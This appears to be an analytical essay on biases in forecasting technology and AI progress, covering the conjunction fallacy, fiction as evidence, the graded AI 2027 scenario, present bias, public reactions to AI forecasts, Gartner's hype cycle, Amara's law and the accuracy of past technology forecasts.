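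The conjunction fallacy depends more on the story. The most famous version describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In a 1983 study, most participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Researchers later repeated a 2001 study by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, using 1,032 participants, and found the effect again for Linda but not for a second character, James. They also found no support for the idea that the effect occurs because people misunderstand the word "and".

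A 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues supports availability outside word lists. According to Read the Sequences' *Availability*, participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many, and that homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. The pattern fits availability, since people hear more about murders. However, someone who accurately counted the deaths reported in the newspaper would make the same mistake, so the study shows that people's beliefs were biased more clearly than it shows that ease of recall caused the bias.

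### Fiction as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has argued that people reason about AI from films and novels as if they were evidence. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* traces his name for this error to a talk in 2003. He set out the argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), where he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time.

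Yudkowsky starts by noting that storytellers choose events for drama. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning. Heroes fighting off an army of robots are more fun to watch, even if that outcome is much less probable. Yudkowsky thinks correcting for this preference would not be enough, because a story can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give three outcomes chances of 45%, 30% and 20%, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details.

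Discussion of the real future then starts from the picture the novelist chose. Someone who asks whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one specific possibility out of an enormous number. Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed to single out a possibility in bits, each of which halves the number that remain. If the capsules are one possibility among 2<sup>100</sup>, then 98 bits of evidence would narrow the field to four. Most of the work of forecasting is narrowing the possibilities, and a person who starts with the film skips it. The film also leads people to discuss who would win a war between humans and machines, and to overlook the many kinds of mind an AI could have.

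The argument also depends on people adjusting too little from this starting picture. Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat a film's plot as something that happened elsewhere, and reason from it as they would from history. He doesn't think they believe the film, and notes that nobody who had seen *The Terminator* hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997. He once reasoned this way himself, when someone used a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain–computer interfaces. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character did not exist.

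These anecdotes make the last premise plausible, but they are not experiments. In the 1973 paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that many readers must have found accidental nuclear war more likely after watching a film about it, but they did not test this. A proper test would randomly assign people to watch a film about AI or about something else, compare the two groups' estimates, and ask them again some weeks later.

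Research on anchoring supports only part of Yudkowsky's argument. People do stay too close to a number when they explicitly compare it with their answer, and journalists invited a similar comparison when they asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.* But he also argued that if glimpsing a single word can shift people's estimates, a two-hour film must distort their judgment much more. The weak results for numbers seen in passing make that inference doubtful. A film may have little effect on someone's judgment until another person brings it up, though this is a guess, since a number on a wheel is very different from a story.

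Fiction can still be useful to a forecaster. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, and a good novel can do both. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to judge how probable something is.

### Errors in both directions

People usually worry that a vivid story makes a risk seem too likely. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of an expedition that seems exceedingly dangerous once someone describes many possible disasters in detail. How easily people can imagine those disasters is a poor guide to how often they happen.

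A film can also make a real risk seem absurd. Someone who laughs off a warning about AI because it reminds them of *The Terminator* has rejected a story about time-travelling robots, which may not be what the warning described. The film is not evidence for or against AI being dangerous. Yudkowsky remarked that there is hardly a better way to spoil the debate than to make everyone start by refuting *The Terminator*.

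Unlike vivid events, events with no memorable precedent seem less likely than they are. In a 1962 study that Tversky and Kahneman cite, the geographer Robert Kates found that people on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the limit of what they needed to worry about. He called them "prisoners of their experience". Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when people can't think of a plausible story that leads to an event, they consider it impossible or very unlikely. They added that one compelling story makes it harder to think of others. The woman who has watched the film about missiles may therefore overestimate the probability of a computer starting a nuclear war and underestimate the probability of everything else that could go wrong.

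An experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, described in the 1974 paper, shows how both errors can arise without any film. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red (a probability of 0.50) or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (0.48). Most preferred the seven draws. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet had the best odds (0.52). People seem to anchor on the chance of a single draw, so they overestimate the probability that every step in a chain will succeed and underestimate the probability of events that can happen in any one of several ways.

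A detailed account of an AI catastrophe comes true only if every step in it happens, and people will tend to overestimate the chance of that. They will tend to underestimate the chance of a catastrophe of some kind, because it can happen in many ways. If there were ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be 26%. Someone who heard the ten stories one at a time could rightly doubt each of them and still be much too confident that no disaster would happen.

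### A detailed scenario and its record

*AI 2027* is a useful test because it is a story about AI that its authors wrote as a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to 2027, when its AI systems take over all its programming and then become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human.

Suppose a reader gives a 40% chance that AI will do all the programming at a leading company by March 2027. If it does, she gives a 50% chance that superintelligence follows by the end of that year. If both happen, she gives a 40% chance that the company is between three and nine months ahead of its rivals, as OpenBrain is. None of these figures looks pessimistic, but the chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8%. Another detail with even odds would reduce it to 4%. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky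 used the Istanbul experiment to show that each added detail makes a forecast less likely, and asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds.

Multiplying the chances lowers confidence in the whole story but not in its simpler parts, so the same reader should still give superintelligence by the end of 2027 at least a 20% chance. She must also use the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If she replaced the 50% with her overall figure of 20%, she would get 3.2% instead of 8%. A critic can make almost anything look impossible by splitting it into enough steps and ignoring the other ways it could happen.

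Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when any particular one is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argued that an inflation forecast of 6% to 9% may be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right.

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another of the authors, praises it highly but lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. His success is some evidence of skill, but people remember that scenario partly because it turned out well, and pay less attention to scenarios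 from 2021 that didn't.

In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, on quantitative measures, AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
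| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% measures the pace of progress, not the share of predictions that came true, and it depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors averaged over categories of prediction, which gave results between 58% and 66%. If they had counted each prediction equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. The grade for one measure, METR's 80% time horizon, also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace the authors had intended to forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace in their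 published graph, which contained an error.

In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the authors wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast since the grading. The author added that the low grade for how much AI speeds up AI research came mostly from a lower estimate of the initial speedup, not from slower growth. Both points suggest that 65% was somewhat too low.

The grading shows that a detailed story can be wrong as a whole and still be useful. No real company had OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months, so the scenario as written had already failed, as the multiplication would suggest. But its general pace was off by only about a third, or less on the other averages. Storytelling also doesn't seem to have caused the misses, because respondents to an ordinary forecasting survey made similar ones. They overestimated the score on the same coding test and underestimated AI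 companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

But the authors were grading their own forecast, and only its least controversial part. The 2025 chapters mostly continued existing trends, while the automation of AI research and the jump to superintelligence come later in the story. Good results over one year are weak evidence for those later predictions, especially since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no connection in its tournament between short-run accuracy and views about long-run risk.

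AI Futures Project calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, AI would advance from automated programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The calculation keeps the scenario's plot but spreads it over a longer period. If the plot is wrong, changing only the dates would be an example of adjusting too little from a starting picture.

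## Present bias and the rejection of unwelcome forecasts

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits over all later ones. It affects what people choose, whereas exponential growth bias, availability and anchoring distort what they forecast. A present-biased person may therefore foresee a new technology accurately and still fail to prepare for it.

### A precaution that is always for next year

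Economists usually describe present bias with a formula called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A person judges a plan today by

$$U=u_0+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta^{t}u_t$$

where $u_0$ is the benefit or cost that falls now and $u_t$ the one that falls in *t* years. The factor δ is ordinary impatience, which takes the same percentage off for each further year of waiting. The factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything that isn't immediate, whether it is one year away or thirty. Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias.

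Suppose a bookkeeper correctly expects software to take over more of his work each year. An evening course would cost him 10 units of effort this year and leave him 16 units better off next year, and the college offers the same course every year. With δ at 0.95, he values his options like this:

| Present bias | Take the course now | Take it next year |
|---|---|---|
| None (β = 1) | 5.20 | 4.94 |
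| Mild (β = 0.9) | 3.68 | 4.45 |
| Strong (β = 0.5) | −2.40 | 2.47 |

Without present bias, he enrols at once. With a β of 0.5, taking the course now is worth −10 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 16, or −2.4, so he declines. Taking it next year looks worthwhile, because β then shrinks the future effort as well as the benefit, so he sincerely resolves to enrol then. When next year comes, the effort is immediate again, the value is again −2.4, and he makes the same resolution for the year after.

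Mild present bias can have the same result for a different reason. With a β of 0.9, the course is worth taking now, but taking it next year always looks slightly better. He would enrol today if he realised that putting it off meant never taking it. He delays because he expects to be more diligent next year than he will be. Economists call such a person naive. His forecast about the software is right throughout, and his only false belief is about his own future diligence.

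People may therefore save too little for different reasons. Some underestimate compound interest, while others know exactly what their money would earn but are present-biased. Showing people the correct figure might help the first group, but the second group already knows it.

### From choices to beliefs

Present bias could still affect forecasts indirectly. Working out what a technology will do in twenty years takes effort now, and any benefit comes later, so a present-biased person may put off the thinking just as the bookkeeper puts off the course. Their forecasts would then be careless, but they would underestimate the technology's effects only if people's first guesses did.

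People can worry more about present harms than distant ones without having present bias. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) reports a University of Zurich study of more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Most of them worried far more about immediate harms from AI, such as misinformation and job losses, than about distant threats to humanity, but they may think the immediate harms are more likely. To detect present bias, a researcher would have to keep the size and probability of a harm the same and change only its date.

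Other biases have more to do with what people believe. Status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, usually concerns choices, as when employees stay in the pension plan their employer picked. It can also affect forecasts if people come to expect the arrangement they want to keep. Normalcy bias is the tendency to underestimate a disaster because life has been normal so far, as the flood-plain residents Kates studied did.

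These categories overlap. Davies and Roy-Stang, in a 2025 review of biases that could affect AI safety, note that researchers have identified more than 200 biases and often have several names for the same one. For each bias they discuss, they consider possible effects on how people perceive AI separately from effects on priorities and action. Many of their AI examples are predictions, and they propose ways to test them. Expecting little to change isn't necessarily an error, as the no-change rule's record in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament showed.

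Motivated reasoning acts on belief directly. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines it as being more likely to arrive at conclusions one wants to arrive at. Nathan Meikle gave the University of Kansas the example of a man whose lifetime chance of cancer is 40%, but who might put it at 20% because he doesn't want cancer and has been healthy so far. But another man with the same healthy past could reach 20% from that history alone. To test for motivated reasoning, researchers therefore have to change how much people want an outcome without changing its probability, which is difficult when the outcome is a future with advanced AI.

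### Experiments on unwelcome forecasts

In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bonner claim that people reject the unpleasant implications of rapid AI progress even when they predicted the growth rate themselves. According to the University of Kansas, they ran two experiments with several hundred Americans. In one question, they asked participants to imagine that AIs equal humans in intelligence in 20 years, and to say how positive they felt about that future. Answers to this question alone can't show that people reject a forecast, since someone who dreads a future may still fully expect it.

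Meikle's doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), had already tested a very similar claim. In one study, 802 Americans chose a statement about whether humans or computers were more intelligent, and by a factor of a hundred, a thousand or a million. They then chose the rate at which computers become more intelligent each year. The survey multiplied their answers out over 50 years, and participants rated their agreement with the result on a scale from 1 to 7. For some participants, the word "chimpanzees" replaced "humans" throughout. Meikle reasoned that people would mind computers overtaking humans more than computers overtaking chimpanzees.

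Average agreement was 4.29 among participants who read about humans and 4.54 among those who read about chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who chose growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Participants who read about humans were less willing to accept the implication, but on average they still leaned slightly towards agreeing, since the midpoint of the scale is 4.

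The implications were also extreme. For someone who began by saying that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, the five available growth rates lead to these results:

| Growth rate chosen | After 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | Humans 608 times more intelligent |
| 25% a year | Computers 70 times more intelligent |
| 50% a year | Computers 638,000 times more intelligent |
| 100% a year | Computers 1.1 trillion times more intelligent |
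| 250% a year | Computers 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> times more intelligent |

Participants who thought the true rate was 10% had to choose between the first two rows. More importantly, Meikle asked how fast computers were improving each year, but added the assumption that the rate would last for half a century. Someone who chose 100% and then balked at a trillion may have concluded that the rate could not last, or that their first answer had been a poor guess. Either response would be reasonable, since an incredible conclusion can be a reason to give up a premise.

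Participants could also doubt that intelligence is a quantity that grows by a percentage. Engineers can measure growth in computing power, but inferring growth in intelligence from it takes a further argument. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that if intelligent beings can't be ranked on a single scale, then intelligence can't be what grows exponentially. METR's results give this doubt some support, because AI models do far worse at operating a computer by sight than at software tasks. Meikle acknowledged that his participants might not have placed humans, chimpanzees and computers on the same scale.

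However, these doubts apply to chimpanzees as much as to humans, so they can explain why people in both groups were lukewarm but not why the groups differed. Wishful thinking might explain the difference, but so might the starting answers, because people who believed that computers were already more intelligent than chimpanzees would find it easy to agree that computers would still be ahead in 50 years. Meikle's comparison did not adjust for this.

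In another of his studies, 639 people rated their agreement with four predictions. One was that by 2060 computers and robots would be able to do most tasks humans can do today. Some people read only that, while others also read either that this would free humans to pursue their passions or that it would create mass unemployment. Across all four predictions, average agreement was 4.16 for the plain versions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones.

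Adding a consequence to a prediction can only make it less likely, so lower agreement with the unpleasant versions is not a mistake in itself. Oddly, adding a pleasant consequence didn't lower agreement at all. Motivated reasoning could explain the difference, but the added consequences were not equally plausible. In one pair, computers far more capable than humans would be able to solve problems such as world hunger in one version and would govern humans in the other. Someone with no preference between the two might well consider the second less likely.

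The last study, with 909 participants, has the same weakness. People agreed more that machines would help humans with essentially all jobs and create prosperity (4.09) than that machines would replace humans in them and create poverty (3.48). But helping with a job is easier than doing all of it. Meikle also varied the growth rate and found that people were less willing to accept the result of fast growth, dated 2055, than that of slow growth, dated 4516. This is reasonable, since machines can presumably still do in 4516 anything they can do by 2055. He had predicted that unpleasant consequences would make people especially reluctant to accept fast growth, but found no significant evidence of this.

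People who don't want AI to match humans, and who let that shape their beliefs, should expect it to happen late. Meikle put questions from two earlier surveys of AI experts to 388 members of the public. The public's median date for a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For a computer that could pass as human in an hour of typed conversation, the public's median was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. The comparison is rough because the experts had answered four to eight years earlier, but it gives no sign that the public was resisting the idea.

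The same people may know little about what AI can already do. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 Americans when computers would manage various tasks. Computers had already managed four of them, including beating a professional at poker, but the median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030, and between 5% and 15% of participants said "never". A computer had beaten four poker professionals earlier that year, so many participants may simply have missed the news.

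According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults for a later experiment in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI that could replace workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and a fourth group read no date. The forecasts barely changed people's views on when jobs would disappear or their support for policies such as retraining. Only the group that read 2060 became significantly more worried about losing their jobs.

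Present bias would predict the reverse, since a loss in two years should weigh more than a loss in 36 years. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. If so, people discounted the nearer forecasts out of doubt, and the experiment doesn't show whether they doubted the claim because it was unpleasant or because it was bold.

Meikle also cites a Gallup poll in which most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, but not their own. Some of this is probably wishful thinking, but if AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs, four-fifths of workers would be right to say that theirs was safe. The poll would show bias only if more workers felt safe than could keep their jobs, or if those most at risk felt as safe as everyone else.

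### Motives for believing in a technology

People who hope for a technology, or sell it, have a motive to believe that it will arrive soon. *How to Think about Progress* (Agar, Whatley and Weijers, 2024) warns against being too optimistic about how quickly technology can advance. Meikle similarly suggested that the experts in his comparison may have predicted dates that were too early, since many of them presumably worked on the problems they expected to be solved. He added that they may instead have erred in the opposite direction, because people who work on a problem every day may notice the obstacles more than the possible breakthroughs.

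One of Meikle's own examples now fits poorly with the view that the public expects too little. He asked Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell called himself more pessimistic than most experts and said it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055, which Meikle took as a sign that they underestimated the technology. But 2025 has passed, and humans still drive nearly all of those miles. By Russell's account, most experts had expected the change even sooner, so they erred in the direction that hope would produce, though that doesn't prove hope was the cause.

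Meikle argued that warning people about a drastic change that never comes does little harm compared with leaving them unaware of one that does. That may be true of a warning, but acting on it can do serious harm. He noted that people will die needlessly if they hand the driving to machines too soon or too late. His argument also gives people a reason to prepare without thinking the change more likely than the evidence suggests. For example, if the bookkeeper had no present bias and his course would help him only if the software arrived, he should take it whenever the probability of that was above 66%.

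## Hype cycles, Amara's law and the record of past forecasts

If hope makes people expect too much of a technology, disappointment might later make them expect too little. In 1995, the consultancy Gartner built this idea into the hype cycle, a model in which inflated expectations are followed by disappointment and slow recovery. Gartner publishes charts that show where it thinks dozens of technologies are in the cycle. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, put Gartner's clients at more than 10,000 companies, including most of the world's 500 largest, so errors in the model could misdirect a lot of investment.

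### The stages and what might cause them

The hype cycle is a curve that plots expectations of a technology over time. In Gartner's description, it begins with an innovation trigger, such as a breakthrough or a product launch, that gets people talking. At the peak of inflated expectations, more people use the product, but there is still more hype than proof that it can do what they need. In the trough of disillusionment, the excitement wears off and early users report poor performance and low returns. Expectations then climb the slope of enlightenment as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off at the plateau of productivity.

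Older models of how innovations spread count users instead of measuring expectations. In the model that Frank Bass developed in the 1960s, the chance that someone who hasn't yet adopted an innovation will do so in a given year is

$$h=p+qF$$

where *F* is the share of people who have already adopted it, *p* is the appeal of the innovation itself and *q* is the strength of imitation. With *p* at 0.01 and *q* at 0.4, the chance is 1% at the start and 21% once half of all people have adopted. The total number of adopters follows an S-curve and never falls, so this model can't produce a trough. Expectations can collapse, and Shi and Herniman place most of the hype curve before adoption has properly begun.

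They also collect several explanations for the rise and fall. Early in a technology's life there is little performance to measure, so people base decisions on what they expect it to do later. A widely shared expectation then becomes a reason to act, because a company that can't judge the technology can still see its competitors investing. Inventors who need money have an incentive to promise a lot, and journalists report the promises. Enthusiasm can fade when projects disappoint, a competing technology looks better, or financial markets fall. Different groups may also lose enthusiasm at different times, since early adopters follow technical publications and later ones follow the mainstream press.

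Alkemade and Suurs examined several thousand publicly expressed expectations about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. They found signs of a hype cycle for all three biofuels they covered.

These mechanisms make a boom and a bust plausible, but none of them guarantees a recovery. A technology recovers only if it becomes useful and cheap enough, which depends more on engineering and demand than on sentiment. The last two stages of the curve are therefore much less certain than the first three.

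### Do technologies follow the curve?

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For tidal power, photovoltaic generation and a way of burning gas made from coal, they compared Gartner's account with the number of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended that Gartner use an explicit mathematical model to measure a technology's position on the curve.

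Steinert returned to the subject six years later in *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016), which looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies. The paper suggested that researchers keep the notion of hype but look for peaks and recoveries within ordinary models of a technology's life. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) is more favorable to the model and offers a theoretical basis for it, but also acknowledges that researchers had had little success verifying the model.

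Estimates of how many technologies complete the cycle differ widely. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 analysis by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which reportedly passed through all five stages. The Economist, extending work by the investor Michael Mullany, combined Gartner's data with its own and concluded that perhaps a fifth go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread use. It also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough never come out.

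The Economist's two figures imply that about half of all technologies enter the trough, since a fifth of all technologies complete the cycle and four-tenths of those that enter the trough recover. Of every ten technologies, roughly two complete the cycle, three enter the trough and never recover, and five never enter it. An investor who bought into every technology in the trough, expecting each to recover, would be wrong more often than right.

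The gap between "most" and "a fifth" probably reflects how strictly each analyst defined the stages. Gartner's sample also favours the model, because its charts feature technologies that people are already excited about. Many useful inventions spread without attracting enough attention to appear on the charts.

### A curve without dates

The hype cycle is hard to refute because it sets no fixed time for any stage. A technology fits the curve if interest in it falls and returns after three years, and if interest hasn't returned after thirty, the technology may still be in the trough. In 1975 a believer in the hype cycle could have placed AT&T's Picturephone in the trough and, decades later, cited video calling as confirmation. The believer could also have placed a technology there that nobody ever revived, and the hype cycle would have given no date by which to call that a mistake.

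The vertical axis is also inconsistently defined. Shi and Herniman note that users of the model switch between expectations and visibility, which can move in opposite directions, as when a scandal makes a technology more visible but lowers expectations of it. An analyst who can choose between news articles, searches, patents and share prices will usually find one that peaks roughly where the model predicts.

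Random changes would often look like a hype cycle. Suppose that attention to a technology rises or falls each year on the toss of a coin. Over ten years there are 1,024 possible sequences, and 968 of them (95%) contain a rise, a later fall and a still later rise. Finding that pattern in a technology's history is therefore almost no evidence for the hype cycle model, unless the analyst specified the size and timing of the swings beforehand. A testable prediction might be that news coverage of a particular technology will fall by half within three years of its peak and that sales will pass a stated level within ten.

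In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a speaker places generative AI past the peak and in the trough, and says that a technology "might actually reach" the plateau eventually. This wording makes the model a weak forecast, because it is consistent with generative AI either recovering or disappearing.

### Amara's law

Amara's law is the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the saying to 1978. But Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says it is unclear when or in what context Amara said it, and that colleagues suggest the 1960s or 1970s.

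The idea behind Amara's law was in print by 1965, when the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider wrote in *Libraries of the Future* that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. He called this a modern maxim, so he presumably didn't invent it. Licklider's version is easier to test because it gives the number of years. It also concerns what people can achieve, whereas Amara's concerns the effect of a technology, which may arrive long after the technology works.

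A common explanation of Amara's law is that people think in straight lines while technology grows exponentially. This explanation works only with an extra assumption. Suppose a technology's effect starts at 1 and doubles every two years, reaching 32 after ten years. A forecaster correctly expects 32 in year ten but imagines steady growth of 3.1 a year until then.

| Year | Actual effect | Straight-line forecast |
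|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 |
| 15 | 181 | 47.5 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 63 |

The forecast is nearly three times too high in year five and sixteen times too low in year twenty, which fits Amara's law. But this forecaster started with a correct and rather bold estimate for year ten. Someone who instead extended the growth of the first two years, half a unit a year, would expect only 6 in year ten and would be too low at every point after year two. Exponential growth bias usually takes this second form in experiments. It can explain why people underestimate the long run, but something else must explain why they overestimate the short run.

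Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the high short-run expectations to technologists who overlook ordinary economic obstacles. A product that works well in a laboratory still has to get past purchasing departments and compatibility checks, staff have to be trained, and people who were managing without it have to change their habits. For example, VideaHealth makes software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists didn't mind the help, but they bought the product for its coloured overlays, which they could show to patients who were reluctant to have a cavity filled. VideaHealth redesigned the product after learning this from dentists.

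Digital music shows, in turn, both of the errors Amara's law describes. MP3 compression made it possible to send songs over the internet, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them, but there were no licences or payment systems to build a business on. An observer then might reasonably have decided that the technology's effect had been exaggerated. Over the next two decades, firms added licensing agreements, the iPod, mobile networks and subscriptions, and streaming reorganised the whole industry. Digitopoly argues that nobody could have forecast this result, because it came from many separate decisions by people responding to local conditions.

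This is a convincing account of music, dentistry and the other cases in the column, nearly all of which ended in success. Technologies that disappear have no large long-run effects to underestimate, so they rarely feature in discussions of Amara's law. Someone who applies the law to a technology that is currently disappointing is assuming that it will succeed.

To test Amara's law, a researcher would have to fix the two periods in advance, say three years and twenty years, and collect forecasts for both before the outcomes were known. The law would fail if the three-year forecasts were mostly too low or the twenty-year forecasts mostly too high. If nobody fixes the periods, the law's defenders can always reply that the long run hasn't arrived yet.

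### Scoring old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*. The book listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds graded each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

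About 45% of the forecasts passed. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the best and worst of them. The judges gave their highest grades to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. They gave their lowest grades to forecasts of short and long human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

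Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were worded too vaguely to grade easily. But when the futurist Andy Hines graded the whole list himself, trying to be strict, his results differed little from the panel's.

How bad 45% is depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or only that most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser finds a clue in a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they considered everything on the second list less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each of the original hundred a probability above 83%.

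If each innovation had an 83% chance of coming true and the outcomes were independent, between about 75 and 91 should have come true. Real innovations aren't independent, so the range should be wider, but the actual count of 45 is still very far below it. Muehlhauser compares this with studies of untrained people answering general knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70–80% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure. He concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though he admits that nobody knows how other experts of 1967 would have rated the same items.

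Albright's score can't show how often the two men expected too little. Their list named things that would happen by 2000, so they could be marked wrong only for expecting too much. A forecast still counted as a success if the innovation arrived in 1975 or became far more important than anyone had imagined.

The variation between fields is more informative. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, far above the average for the whole list. Kay (1998) reached a related conclusion in *The future is not what it used to be*, without a scoring panel. He wrote that someone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. He suggested that this one extraordinary sector may have misled people into thinking everything was changing quickly.

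Kahn and Wiener mostly expected too much over a period of thirty-three years, which most people would consider a long run. Their record counts against Amara's law outside electronics, although their list mixes inventions with the effects of inventions.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Expertise in the particular field did not improve accuracy, and general technical expertise improved it little if at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Forecasters were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technology than at predicting the technology itself.

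Science fiction writers have a similar record in their non-fiction. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports how the research firm Arb scored several hundred predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who Leech says "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Arb found the predictions in 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. Among the predictions it could clearly mark right or wrong, Asimov and Clarke were right a little under half the time and Heinlein about a third of the time.

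Hit rates of a bit less than half for technology forecasts mean little unless we know how hard the predictions were. A forecaster can score 100% by making only easy predictions, such as that people will still use bicycles. Hit rates are more useful for comparing forecasts of similar difficulty, or for checking whether forecasters were right as often as their stated confidence implied.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the length of time ahead had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and shorter-term forecasts did better than longer-term ones. Dan Luu evaluated a number of well-known futurists and found that those who applied a few big ideas to every subject, with a superficial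 knowledge of each subject, tended to do badly. He admits that he picked his examples of good forecasters from memory, which may have biased the comparison.

### Forecasts about AI

Early AI researchers greatly overestimated how quickly the field would progress. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Disappointment contributed to two "AI winters", periods of reduced funding and interest that began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. AI has therefore had at least two troughs, whereas the hype cycle has only one. A defender of the model could treat each wave of AI as a separate technology, which would fit the history but make the model even harder to refute.

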